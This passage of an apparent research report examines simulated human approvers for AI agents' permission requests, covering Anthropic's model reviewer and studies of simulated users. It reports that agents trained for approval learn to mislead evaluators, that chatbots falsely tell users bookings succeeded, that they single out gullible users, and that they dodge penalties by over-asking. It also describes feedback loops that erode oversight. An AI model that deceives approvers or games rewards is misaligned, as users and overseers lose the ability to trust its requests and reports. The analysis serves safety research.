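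The reviewer also changes over time. By August, Anthropic was giving it more context, such as whether a code repository is public and whether a command could discard unsaved work. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, had tested the reviewer with synthetic attacks. It missed 12% of them before Anthropic strengthened it and 7% afterward. These attacks were more malicious than an agent's ordinary mistakes, so the figures aren't comparable with the 17%. A developer who used this reviewer as a stand-in for people would get a different approver after each update, even if the people hadn't changed.

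### The same 1,053 commands

In Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, the model reviewer judged the same dangerous commands as the testers, so their decisions can be compared directly. Anthropic reports that the reviewer blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and testers denied 6 that the reviewer allowed. The other figures in the table are calculated from the totals.

| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
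|---|---|---|---|
| Person denied | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The person and the reviewer gave the same answer on 247 commands, or 23%. Two approvers with these denial rates who ignored the commands would have agreed on about 22%, so Cohen's kappa is close to zero:

$$\kappa = \frac{0.235 - 0.216}{1 - 0.216} \approx 0.02$$

The reviewer was much better than the testers at stopping dangerous commands, but its answers were a very poor match for theirs. A script that approved everything would have matched the testers on 910 of the 1,053 commands (86%).

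People denied 15% of the commands that the reviewer blocked and 5% of those it allowed, so the low kappa doesn't mean that their ideas of danger were unrelated. The reviewer was so much stricter than people that kappa couldn't have exceeded 0.04 even if it had blocked every command that people denied. The two tended to miss the same commands, and a person checking the commands that the reviewer allowed would have added only six catches, raising the total from 89.0% to 89.6%.

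Anthropic doesn't report how often two testers agreed about the same command. Lapses of attention are partly random, so two testers might also have had a low kappa with each other. Without that comparison, it's hard to say how much better an imitation could have done.

Making the reviewer more lenient would not be enough to make it a realistic stand-in for the testers. If it allowed a random 85% of the commands it now blocks, its catch rate would match the testers' 13.6% and its agreement with them would rise to 77%. But kappa would still be only about 0.01, because the reviewer would block only about 21 of the 143 commands that people denied. It also wouldn't reproduce the testers' lower catch rate late in a session, since its own catch rate stayed flat.

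People can also be stricter than the model reviewer. Claude Code users deny about 3% of permission prompts, whereas the reviewer blocked 0.4% of Anthropic employees' ordinary actions. The comparison is loose because many of those actions would never have produced a prompt. But people probably deny some harmless requests because they want the work done differently, and a reviewer that looks only for danger would allow those requests.

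### People and models on phone permissions

The testers' commands were all dangerous. In *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?*, Groschupp, Lain and colleagues (2025) compared people and models on a wider mix of requests. They asked 307 people in the United States and Britain whether 14 popular phone apps should have access to things such as the camera or contacts. Some questions gave only the app and the permission, while others also described what the user was doing at the time. They gave six language models the same information and instructions to weigh usefulness against security.

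Each model chose the same answer as the majority of people on 75% to 86% of the 111 questions. Two of the models were also checked against all 14,682 individual decisions and matched only 66% to 67% of them. Always answering "deny" would have matched 56%. Every participant had also written a short statement of their preferences. Giving the models this statement raised the match to about 70%, but the effect for individual participants ranged from a gain of 55 percentage points to a loss of 33.

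Six of the questions described requests with no good justification, such as access unrelated to the app's purpose. People denied these only 55% of the time. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 denied all six, while Grok 3 and DeepSeek-V3 denied three. Changing the model could therefore make a simulated approver much stricter or more lenient, even with the same instructions.

A sampled annotator also needs an estimate of how people would split on each request. GPT-4o's confidence in its answer had a correlation of 0.51 with the share of people who gave the same answer, but for GPT-4.1 the correlation was −0.02. A developer therefore can't assume that 80% of people would allow a request because a model is 80% confident in "allow".

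Participants later reviewed 611 cases in which GPT-4o, using their own statement, had disagreed with them about allowing or denying access. They sided with the model in 49% of these cases. The rate was about 60% when they had originally allowed the request and 27% when they had denied it. Some had probably answered carelessly at first, but participants also saw the model's reasons, so automation bias may explain some of the changes.

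In the studies by Groschupp and colleagues and by Wu and colleagues, the models were about as strict as people or stricter. The disagreements that Groschupp and colleagues report imply that GPT-4o without personal statements denied about 56% of requests, the same as people, and Mistral's model about 68%. In the data from Wu and colleagues, a model without the person's past decisions would have allowed about 55% of requests, while people allowed 69%. Both gaps are far smaller than the one in Anthropic's experiment, probably because participants in these two studies had nothing else to do and didn't have to review a long run of safe commands first.

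### Models that play customers

Most research on models that simulate people has them play customers. A common test is τ-bench, in which a customer-service agent helps a simulated customer change a flight or return a purchase. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer in 165 of these tasks and compared them with 31 models.

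The researchers scored each model from 0 to 100 by averaging six comparisons with people. These covered communication style, how much information customers gave at a time, how they handled uncertainty, how they reacted to problems, how often the agent succeeded, and how customers rated the agent. The best model, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, compared with 92.7 when one group of people was scored against another.

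The simulated customers were too cooperative and too alike. GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages, compared with 15.3% for people, and only 1.0% of its messages were short, compared with 29.0% for people. Models tended to give every detail at once. When something went wrong, people were more likely to complain, while models often politely suggested another approach. Most of the general-purpose models inflated the agent's success rate, which was 63.6% with people and up to 77.8% with a simulated customer.

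More capable models did not reliably imitate people better, and four models built specifically to imitate people scored only 46.9 to 67.2. Zhou and colleagues wrote a prompt for GPT-5-mini based on the differences they had found. In a small test on 50 tasks, the prompt made some of the model's behaviour more human, but the overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

An agent's measured performance also depends on which model simulates the user. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) kept the same agent and changed only the model playing the customer. The agent's success rate on retail tasks ranged from 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer to 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5.

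They then selected 18 tasks at six levels of difficulty and recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to play the customer. To measure how well simulation predicted results with people, they used a calibration error:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_i w_i\,\bigl|\,s_i^{\text{human}} - s_i^{\text{simulated}}\bigr|$$

At each difficulty level *i*, *s* is the agent's success rate and *w* is the level's share of the human conversations. The error was 15.1 percentage points for participants in the United States. The same simulated customer represented speakers of Standard American English (an error of 11.7 points) much better than speakers of African American Vernacular English (20.3 points).

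The average success rate hid most of this error. It was 50% with simulated customers, because of how the researchers had chosen the tasks, and 45.2% with people in the United States. But with people, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks it had always failed in simulation, and only 39.0% of the time on tasks where its simulated success rate had been 60%.

Some of this error probably comes from how the tasks were selected. Each task's difficulty was based on only five simulated conversations, so the tasks with no successes would include some where the agent was unlucky. A fresh set of simulated conversations would probably match the human results somewhat better.

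### What carries over from customers to approvers

Some of these differences hardly matter for permission requests, because a customer explains a problem and supplies details, while an approver may only click a button. In Zhou and colleagues' scores, communication style accounts for about two fifths of the gap between DeepSeek-V3.1 and people, but a simulated approver could be far too polite and still allow and deny the right actions. The participants in both studies were also playing a role, with none of their own purchases at stake, and Zhou and colleagues warn that their results may not extend to coding.

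The lack of pushback is more likely to matter. A simulated customer that goes along with an agent's mistakes would probably make a lenient approver. The evidence is indirect, though, because Zhou and colleagues counted certain kinds of words across whole conversations and didn't isolate responses to specific errors. Google Research's *ConvApparel* is better suited to this question because it randomly assigned people to a helpful or a deliberately unhelpful agent, so researchers can check whether simulated users become dissatisfied when people do.

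The results also suggest that a model's instructions affect whether it errs by being too strict or too lenient. Models told to assess requests were usually at least as strict as people, while models told to play a customer objected less than people did. No study here gave one model the same permission requests under both kinds of instruction, so this explanation is tentative. If it's right, a developer can't predict how strict a simulated person will be from how well the same model performs as a reviewer.

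### When a persona becomes a caricature

A developer might try to correct excessive cooperation by describing a more difficult person in the prompt. *RealUserSim* (Zhu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) found that models often exaggerate such descriptions, some more than others. When the prompt described the customer as extremely distraught, Llama 3-70b wrote stage directions such as "sobbing", while GPT-4o simply said it was really upset. Across the benchmark, behavioural instructions increased GPT-5-mini's average message from 514 to 1,218 characters and its rate of frustrated words from 2.1% to 16.7%, but barely changed GPT-4o's frustration rate.

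The same could happen with a prompt that says "you are tired and distracted". One model might ignore it and another might approve everything. Researchers already write prompts of this kind. For example, *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) includes instructions for a simulated user to act like a real person with limited patience and cognitive load.

Zhu and colleagues had more success basing simulated users on real people. For each of 7,275 users in a public collection of chatbot conversations, they wrote a profile of habits such as repeating words or leaving out punctuation, with quotations where possible. With these profiles, simulated conversations matched the real ones on 45.3% of comparisons, up from 24.2% without them. Technical knowledge, one of the five things compared, matched about 93% of the time with or without a profile. On the other four, the match rate rose from about 7%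 to 33%. GPT-4o played both the user and the assistant and also judged the matches, so people might have judged the results differently.

Although the profiles describe how people write and not how they decide, they affected what simulated customers agreed to. In one airline task, the customer wanted to cancel two reservations. A simulated customer with a terse profile told the agent to "proceed with cancelling the reservations as listed", and the agent cancelled four. In another task, the customer was supposed to ask for a refund five times and then give up without cancelling, but a simulated customer with a hesitant profile agreed to cancel at the first attempt.

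Both look like mistakes that a human approver might make, but Zhu and colleagues attribute them to the simulated customer's profile interfering with its task instructions. A person who writes hesitantly still knows whether they want to cancel their flight. A simulated approver could therefore make a realistic number of bad approvals for unrealistic reasons, and its errors might not change as a person's would when a developer changed the prompt or the task.

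### Simulated people who change with the prompt

Developers may also want to use simulated approvers to compare two versions of a permission prompt. In an experiment with people, random assignment ensures that similar groups see each version. But Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026) found in *The Illusion of Intervention* that a simulated person can change along with the treatment, even when the model is given the same persona in both conditions.

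A persona usually leaves out most facts about a person, and the model fills them in from the other text it reads. Lin and colleagues give the example of a 30-year-old man who talks to a health coach. The model may start answering as a serious athlete if the coach uses technical language, or as someone less active if the coach speaks in general terms. A difference in satisfaction could then reflect the change in the man rather than the quality of the coach. The researchers call this user drift.

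To detect it, they asked simulated people about things that the treatment shouldn't affect, such as race or citizenship. They then measured how far the answers differed between the two conditions, *A* = 0 and *A* = 1:

$$\text{TVD} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_z \bigl|\,P(z \mid A=1) - P(z \mid A=0)\bigr|$$

Here *z* stands for each possible answer. The result is 0 if the answers have the same distribution in both conditions and 1 if they don't overlap at all. For most models, the researchers tested 100 personas 30 times in each condition. They found substantial drift in opinion surveys and in conversations about books and films, although the amount varied by model. Chance alone produces a value somewhat above 0, so a small value isn't good evidence of drift.

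Adding details to the persona often helped. In the surveys, details closely related to the question reduced the drift, but region, income, education and marital status initially increased it for several models. In the conversations, adding details made little difference for GPT-OSS-20B.

Hossain and colleagues showed volunteers four versions of a permission prompt, and their experiment would be easy to repeat with simulated approvers. But the model might answer as an experienced programmer when shown a full technical log and as a beginner when shown a short description. The log would then appear to improve people's judgment even if it didn't help real approvers. A developer could check for this by asking the simulated approvers about their experience. If 60% said they were programmers after seeing the log and 30% after seeing the short description, the distance would be 0.3. Stating the person's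 job and technical experience in the persona might reduce that distance.

### Does a simulated approver get tired?

No published study seems to have told a model to respond as a person to a long series of warnings or permission requests and compared any decline in its scrutiny with that of people. The closest evidence is the flat catch rate of Anthropic's reviewer, but Anthropic designed that reviewer to judge well rather than to imitate people.

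A model has no obvious reason to habituate as people do. It works out each answer from the text it receives, so it can't react to earlier requests unless the developer includes them in that text. If the developer does include them, repeated approvals could make the model more lenient, as when Anthropic's reviewer treated an earlier approval as consent to a later action. This leniency might look like habituation in a log, but a night's break wouldn't reverse it if the text stayed the same.

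*Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026), which studied repeated content in simulations of social media users, also gives reason for caution because the effects of repetition depended on the model. The researchers dropped three of the seven small models in their pilot for not following the rating instructions, giving answers that were hard to process or writing too much. The study concerns how people come to believe or like things they see repeatedly, so it doesn't test whether they stop looking closely.

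*Chatsparent* (Marwah, Pallagani and colleagues, 2026) uses "cognitive fatigue" to mean a language model's gradual loss of coherence as it generates text, which is different from human tiredness. Models can also perform worse when they have too much to process. *LLM-based Human Simulations Have Not Yet Been Reliable* (2025) cites work in which performance fell by 50% to 60% at the highest load. A simulated approver might therefore get worse during a long session, but its errors wouldn't necessarily resemble a tired person's. According to the same review, models may also recognise a test and change their answers, which would be a particular problem in a test of vigilance.

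A more promising approach is to represent attention and memory separately from the language model. *The Indispensable Role of User Simulation in the Pursuit of AGI* (2025) recommends this because models may not reproduce human limits on attention and working memory. *COGENT* (2026) is a simulator of desktop users with separate parts for perception, memory, the user's state and choosing actions. A developer can edit one part and trace how the change affects behaviour. In tests against recordings of people, COGENT reproduced their behaviour better than ordinary computer-use agents did.

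For permission requests, such a simulator could count how many similar requests the person had recently seen and lower the chance that they read the next one as the count rose. The language model would then judge only the requests that the simulated person had read. The developer would still need human data to set how quickly that chance falls, because nothing in an instruction like "you have answered 71 requests and are tired" would lead the model to the 54% catch rate estimated from the app-store experiment.

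## What does an agent learn from an approver unlike the people it will meet?

Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behavior earned an agent a high reward with its training approver. If asking that approver for permission earned a high reward, the agent will ask users too, even if they are much worse at spotting danger. No published experiment seems to have trained agents with different permission approvers and then compared their behavior with real users. The rest of this section therefore relies on arithmetic and on experiments with other kinds of simulated users and evaluators.

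### When is it worth asking?

In an invented example, an agent considers an action that gains 1 point if it goes well and loses 20 if it goes badly, which happens with probability 0.1. The agent can act without asking, decline for 0 points, or ask for permission and lose 0.1 points for taking the user's time. Acting without asking is worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 20 = −1.1 points on average, so an agent with no approver should decline.

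Write *p* for the chance that the action is dangerous, *c* for the approver's catch rate and *f* for the false-denial rate. Then

$$\text{value of asking} = (1-p)(1-f) - 20\,p\,(1-c) - 0.1$$

With a perfect approver, asking is worth 0.8. It is worth about −0.96 with an approver who catches 13.6% of dangerous requests (the rate for Anthropic's testers) and wrongly denies 3% of harmless ones (the rate for ordinary users). At that false-denial rate, asking beats declining only if the approver catches more than about 61% of dangerous requests.

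The table repeats the calculation with the rates that Hossain and colleagues measured for their plainest and fullest prompts. The last column gives the range of *p* in which asking is the agent's best choice. The agent should act without asking when *p* is below that range and decline when *p* is above it.

| Approver | Value of asking when *p* is 10% | Asking is best when *p* is |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.80 | 0.5% to 90% |
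| Volunteers with the fullest prompt | 0.19 | 1.6% to 13.3% |
| Volunteers with the plainest prompt | −0.37 | 2.0% to 6.9% |
| Anthropic's testers | −0.96 | 4.7% to 4.8% |
| Approves everything | −1.20 | Never |

With approvers like the testers, the range of risk in which asking is worthwhile almost disappears, and the agent has to rely on its own judgment. But an agent trained with a perfect approver would learn to ask about actions that are up to 90% likely to be disastrous.

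The result depends on the payoffs, which are arbitrary. If the penalty for the bad outcome were 5 points instead of 20, asking the testers would be worth 0.34 and acting without asking 0.40, so asking would be a small waste of time rather than a serious mistake. The example also assumes that the agent can estimate the danger, which is hard when it misunderstands what the user wanted.

### What each kind of stand-in would teach

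A perfect approver teaches the agent to rely on the approver instead of being careful itself. If the agent proposes a reckless deletion in training, the approver denies it and the agent loses 0.1 points. The damage never happens, so the agent has little reason to learn which deletions are dangerous. A developer could correct for this by penalizing the agent for each denial. In the example, the penalty would have to be about 18 points, nearly as much as the damage, to stop the agent from asking about actions that are more than 4.8% likely to be dangerous.

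An agent trained with a tireless approver learns to ask without limit, because the hundredth request gets the same scrutiny as the first. With human approvers, each request can make later ones less safe. Suppose an approver's catch rate is 75% and falls at the pace estimated for static warnings in the app-store experiment. One extra request then lowers the catch rate by about half a percentage point for every request after it. If 50 more requests follow, each with a 10% chance of being dangerous, the extra request leads to a loss of about 0.5 points from missed dangers, five times the 0.1-point penalty for making it.

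Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, trained a coding model that asked too many questions. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that the model learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since it couldn't be penalised for code it hadn't written. The share of responses with edits fell until Cursor changed the reward. The users were real people, so the cause was a flaw in the reward rather than a stand-in that never tired of questions, but the incentive was the same because asking carried no penalty.

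Some current models also seem to ask too much. *DelegationBench* (2026) gives models a standing policy and tests whether they follow it in choosing to act or ask. They acted without a required approval in 2 of 600 cases, but when the policy allowed them to act, they were right 73.5% of the time. The size and direction of this gap varied between types of task. Some models also asked again after receiving approval. The benchmark doesn't show whether training with simulated users caused any of this, though a simulated approver that draws a new annotator for every request would encourage repeated asking.

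A lenient approver teaches the agent that asking is a formality. In the example, asking someone who approves everything is always worth 0.1 points less than acting, so the agent will stop asking if the software allows it. If the reward subtracts 20 points for damage, the agent has to judge the risk itself and will decline anything more than 4.8% likely to go wrong, which would make it more careful than an agent trained with a perfect approver. But if the reward only checks whether the task got done, nothing discourages the agent from doing damage along the way.

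A predictable approver teaches the agent which requests succeed. The fixed rules that Oh and colleagues wrote for Proactivity-Gym ignore a message's wording, so the agent gains nothing by changing it. A model approver reads the wording, and an agent that makes thousands of requests can learn which phrasings it tends to accept. If those phrasings don't sway people, the agent has wasted its training. It is worse if they do, because the agent has then learned to get approval for requests that should be denied.

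### Agents that went from simulated users to real ones

*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) provides the cleanest test of whether the choice of simulated user affects the trained model. The researchers trained copies of a small language model as writing and chat assistants and changed only the simulated user. One simulator was a model instructed to play a person. Another was the same model trained further on what real people had written to chatbots. The same two language models scored the conversations in both cases.

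The researchers then had 283 people write a blog post, a story or a personal statement with two assistants side by side and choose the better reply at each turn. People preferred the assistant trained with the role-playing simulator to the untrained one 50.6% of the time, which is no improvement. They preferred the assistant trained with the more realistic simulator to the untrained one 58.1% of the time, and to the other trained assistant 57.3% of the time.

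This difference was not visible in the training scores. The table shows each assistant's average score, out of 100, when talking to different simulators.

| Assistant's training | With the role-playing simulator | With the simulator based on human data | With a second simulator based on other human data |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.5 | 60.9 | 61.1 |
| Role-playing simulator | 88.5 | 72.9 | 73.0 |
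| Simulator based on human data | 88.7 | 82.5 | 82.8 |

The two trained assistants score almost equally when tested with the role-playing simulator, but about ten points apart with the others. Testing an agent with a simulator it wasn't trained with can therefore reveal a problem that testing with its training simulator would miss. Such a test can still overestimate the benefit of training. The assistant trained with the role-playing simulator scored 12 points higher than the untrained one when tested with either of the more realistic simulators, but people noticed no improvement. The simulators may not be the only reason for this difference, because the people also did different tasks and judged by their own standards.

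Suh and colleagues also tried to improve the role-playing simulator by starting with a real person's first message and by adding personas such as "impatient". Both changes helped on a benchmark built from real conversations, but the resulting assistants still lost to the one trained with the simulator based on human data. Using a larger model to play the user helped when the researchers trained it on human data, but didn't reliably help when it only role-played. For approvers, this suggests that a developer with a limited budget should collect human decisions before paying for a more capable model approver.

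However, none of these people were answering permission requests. The choice of simulator mattered most in creative writing and editing, while the differences in maths and coding were too small to be statistically reliable. The researchers suggest that tasks with a correct answer depend more on problem-solving than on how the assistant deals with the user. Permission requests involve both, because a command's effect is a matter of fact, but whether the user wants that effect depends on the user.

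*Beyond Cooperative Simulators* comes closer to the problem of overreach. It trained two versions of a customer-service agent to imitate successful conversations. The first version's training conversations were all with the usual cooperative simulator, while the second's also included simulated customers who were terse, distracted or reluctant to share information. Then 36 people played customers in 239 live chats without knowing which version they were talking to.

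| Outcome | Cooperative simulator only | More varied customers added |
|---|---|---|
| Task succeeded | 29.5% | 36.4% |
| Agent took an unwanted action | 18.6% | 10.2% |
| Tool calls per chat | 7.93 | 4.98 |
| Turns per chat | 13.5 | 15.2 |

The second agent talked slightly more and acted less, as one would hope from an agent that has met difficult customers. The evidence is not very strong. If each version had about half the chats, the 95% interval for the drop in unwanted actions runs from roughly 0 to 17 percentage points, and the rise in success could easily be chance. In the researchers' task-by-task comparison, however, the varied customers doubled the odds of success. Another limitation is that the participants were following scenarios, so an unwanted action didn't affect their own money or bookings.

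Real people can also be easier to deal with than a simulator. When Qian and colleagues replaced their simulated user with five doctoral students, the agents tended to do better. The students were supposed to judge the agents' questions and answers without revealing the solution, but they sometimes gave hints. An approver might add "but only the local ones" to a denial, which helps the agent more than a bare "deny". An agent trained on bare denials would have no practice using such a correction.

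Another recent simulator, *MIMESIS* (2026), learned from human conversations and 13 realistic patterns of behaviour. Agents trained with it did better with nine unfamiliar simulated users than agents trained with GPT-5.5. That is encouraging, but the results from Suh and colleagues are a reason to wait for a test with people.

### Does training for approval make bad answers harder to catch?

In the experiments so far, the simulated user was mainly part of the agent's environment. When an approver also determines the reward, the agent has a direct incentive to get approval, deserved or not. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested what happens to human judgment under this kind of training. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.)

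The models answered questions about long passages or wrote short programs. Human evaluators couldn't supply enough rewards for training, so automatic stand-ins did. For programs, the stand-in approved anything that passed the two easiest tests in the data set, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own. For questions, the stand-ins were two reward models, one trained on human judgments on this task and the other on people's general preferences between chatbots.

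People then judged outputs from before and after training and earned bonuses for correct judgments. They had three minutes for each answer to a question and ten for each program. The catch rate here is the share of wrong outputs that they rejected.

| Task and stand-in | Rise in human approval | Catch rate before training | Catch rate after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 59.0% | 34.9% |
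| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 53.3% | 29.8% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 70.4% | 52.1% |

The outputs were hardly more correct than before. Evaluators spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds compared with 540), so carelessness can't easily explain the lower catch rates. Models trained on actual correctness misled people much less often.

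The programming stand-in's decisions had a correlation of 0.59 with human ones, close to the 0.63 correlation between different people. A stand-in can therefore match people about as well as they match each other on ordinary outputs and still reward a model for errors that people miss.

Later work cast doubt on how large the effect is. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, found that the training code had cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of the questions couldn't be answered from what remained, so the model had little chance of learning to answer correctly. The reward models' input didn't include the passages, so they had no basis for scoring correct answers above incorrect ones.

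They reran the question task with the general reward model. With the full passages, a newer language model and some smaller changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the model no longer gained reward at the expense of accuracy. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the model still didn't gain reward at the expense of accuracy. So the cut passages explain why the model couldn't learn the task, but they can't be the only reason for the original result.

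Chandna and colleagues found that about a third of the programming problems had also been cut short, but they didn't repeat the human evaluation or retrain the programming model. According to them, Wen's team regards the limited information as part of a realistic design. Chandna's team accepts that optimising for approval can give models an incentive to mislead people, and disputes only how strongly this experiment supports that claim.

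The dispute matters for permission requests because real approvers often lack the evidence too. In the report.csv example from Hossain and colleagues, the short prompt didn't show that the file held raw invoice data. An approver who sees only that prompt can reward a request for looking harmless but can't check whether it is harmless. Training with such an approver would repeat the flaw that Chandna and colleagues found, even if the approver perfectly imitated a person reading the same prompt.

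### A few lenient users can be enough

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied a model that can tell its users apart. They trained chatbots on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in four settings, including booking travel and talking to people about personal problems. Some of the simulated users gave harmful replies a thumbs-up.

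The chatbots had safety training and at first behaved well in nearly all of the settings, but they learned harmful behaviour within a few rounds. In the travel setting, the booking tool always failed, but users couldn't see this. They gave bad ratings when the chatbot admitted the error, so it learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. A user who approves an agent's action but can't see the result is in a similar position.

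When the researchers reduced the share of users who rewarded harmful replies to 2% in the setting about personal problems, the model learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and behaved badly only with them. Its scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language were the same as before training. A small lenient minority in a pool of sampled annotators could likewise teach an agent to behave badly only with them, if the agent can recognise them, for example from earlier approvals in the session. An average over the whole pool would barely change.

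Adding safety data as a safeguard had little effect, even when it made up as much as 75% of the training data. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations often worked better, but in the travel setting the chatbot then began discouraging people from booking at all, a behavior that was harder to detect.

Williams and colleagues didn't test any of this with real users, partly for ethical reasons. They also chose settings in which they expected problems, and their models were small by current standards. Their results show what training can produce when some users reward harmful behaviour, but not how often real users reward it. Chandna and colleagues, one of whom also worked on the Williams study, say that optimising for user feedback has since given production systems an incentive to mislead people.

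### The feedback loop from tired approvals

Once an agent is in use, its developer can replace the simulated reward with the reactions of real users. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that this could make human oversight steadily worse. A tired user approves a plan without examining it, and the developer counts the approval as a success. Training then favours plans that are easy to approve, such as confident, oversimplified summaries. Users examine these even less and approve more of them, so training favours them further.

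The researchers call this loop "potential", and nobody has observed all of it in one system. The evidence for its links varies.

| Link | Best evidence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated requests make people less careful | In the app-store experiment, the catch rate fell from 87% to 64% in three weeks | A study that follows the same people as they supervise an agent |
| User reactions become rewards | Cursor does this with its coding model | Evidence that a company rewards permission approvals in particular |
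| Training for approval makes bad outputs harder to catch | Wen and colleagues found this with people, but the size of the effect is in dispute | A test with permission requests |
| Persuasive requests get less scrutiny | Doctors often gave up correct answers when they thought a source supported a language model's wrong one | A test of whether scrutiny keeps falling as the agent adapts |

Cursor releases a new version of its model as often as every five hours, based on signals such as whether users keep the agent's edits or send a dissatisfied reply. Turan similarly proposes software that adjusts which actions need permission according to what the reviewer has approved and rejected.

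Approvals would make poor training data even without the rest of the loop. If 10 of 1,000 requests are dangerous, an approver who catches 13.6% of the dangerous ones and wrongly denies 3% of the safe ones will allow 969 requests. About 0.9% of those are dangerous, compared with 1% before review. Only one or two of the 31 denied requests are dangerous, so an agent trained on these decisions would mostly learn to avoid harmless things that users dislike.

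Jackson and colleagues reasonably counter that a model that cheats in a simulation just gets a higher score, whereas real users trying to get something done will notice. Cursor did spot the drop in editing and fix it, and in a comparison between versions, training on user reactions reduced dissatisfied replies by 3.1%. Training on reactions works for faults that users notice, but someone who approves a command that leaks a password may never find out, so their reaction will count in the agent's favour.

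Mitchell and colleagues propose breaking the loop at several points, for example by making users record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation, or by removing productivity targets that reward quick approvals. They also want developers to check approvals against an independent measure of how well people are reviewing before training on those approvals. One of their newer ideas is to track whether an agent's messages become more confident or easier to skim as its users show signs of fatigue. This could help show whether scrutiny keeps falling as the agent adapts, but the researchers acknowledge that employers could also use the records to monitor their staff.

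## Which human failings should a stand-in copy, and how can its likeness be checked?

Which human failings a stand-in should copy depends on whether its answers serve as labels, as part of the agent's environment or as a test. An agent learns to leave the checking to others if its approver never misses a danger, but it can exploit an approver that misses dangers as people do.

### Labels should reflect considered judgement

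A label should match what people would decide if they had the relevant facts and time to read them. If a developer uses someone's hurried click on "allow" as a label, the agent learns to treat the action as right.

Approvers' lapses do the most harm when they follow a pattern. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) analyses a formal model in which an evaluator scores an agent's answers. In this model, a sufficiently capable agent is certain to generalise badly if the evaluator makes mistakes in training and the agent can learn when those mistakes occur. The worry is that the agent learns to predict what the evaluator will accept rather than what is true. People often miss dangers hidden inside scripts, and an agent could easily learn that pattern.

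People can disagree even after careful thought, and labels should preserve that disagreement. Each label should also record the answer to a specific question. Yan distinguishes between what a task authorises and what a person's own policy allows, and the two can conflict. For example, booking an airport ride that the user requested is part of the task, but the user may still want the agent to ask first.

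### A simulated world should include the lapses

When a stand-in is part of the training environment, the agent has to learn from it what happens after asking a real person. Approval from someone who may not have read the request is weak evidence that an action is safe. The agent can learn this only if some approvals in training lead to bad outcomes.

The risk is that the agent will learn to exploit the lapses instead. Williams and colleagues trained chatbots that learned to mislead the gullible 2% of simulated users. When given a hidden scratchpad to reason in, the trained models tended to justify whatever training had rewarded, so a developer might not spot the problem by reading their reasoning. *ARGUS* (2026) found that, in tests with ordinary simulated users, 48% to 61% of the agent's successes came from conversations in which the simulated user had broken its instructions, for example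 by giving way unconditionally when the agent struggled. Training on task success alone could reward an agent for finding such lapses.

A developer can remove much of this incentive by using the approver's answer only to decide whether the action goes ahead, and basing the reward on a separate check of what the action was worth. Suppose an agent is considering a dangerous action that would do 20 points of damage. The approver denies it 75% of the time if the agent describes it plainly, and 30% of the time if the agent describes it reassuringly.

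| Reward rule | Plain request | Reassuring request | Dropping the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point for each approval | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0 |
| 20 points lost for each harmful action carried out | −5 | −14 | 0 |

The approver has the same lapses under both rules. The agent gains by misleading the approver under the first rule, but under the second, misleading the approver is its worst option and dropping the plan is its best.

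The reward must still depend on the user's wishes. Deleting a branch is overreach if the user clicked "allow" without looking, but not if they knowingly agreed. So the simulation needs two answers to each request. The answer the person would give after reading and understanding the request should determine the reward, and the answer they actually click should determine what happens next. The agent should also lose reward for going ahead after a denial, even a mistaken one, or it will learn to overrule people.

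This works only if the separate check finds harm that the approver missed. If both overlook a leaked password, the agent still gets the reward. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* also proves that a risk remains even if an evaluator makes no mistakes in training, when it would make them under conditions that training didn't cover.

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020) proposed an earlier kind of separation, in which the agent gets feedback before it acts, on a different action from the one it takes. An action that corrupts the feedback therefore can't raise its own score. This separation would not be enough to stop a misleading permission request, which influences the approver as soon as they read it.

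### Tests should range from careful to careless approvers

Testing agents with only a careful approver can hide most of the difference in how dangerous they are. Suppose one agent makes ten dangerous requests in a thousand and another makes two. An approver who catches 90% of dangerous requests lets through, on average, one from the first agent and 0.2 from the second, so the agents look almost equally safe. An approver who allows everything lets through ten from the first and two from the second.

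Testing with several approvers shows how much an agent's safety depends on the person supervising it. Some approvers should wrongly deny harmless requests, to test whether the agent accepts a refusal or looks for a workaround.

### Sensitivity and criterion

To build any of these approvers, a developer has to measure how people decide. Signal detection theory, which researchers also use to study baggage screeners, separates two reasons someone might approve a dangerous request. The approver may not be able to tell dangerous requests from harmless ones, or may notice that something looks wrong and allow the request anyway.

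The theory assumes that every request looks suspicious to some degree, that dangerous ones look more suspicious on average, and that the approver denies anything above a threshold. Sensitivity, written *d*′, is the distance between the two averages. The criterion, *c*, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them, and a higher value means more reluctance to deny. With *H* for the catch rate and *F* for the false-denial rate,

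$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(H) - \Phi^{-1}(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\Phi^{-1}(H) + \Phi^{-1}(F)\right]$$

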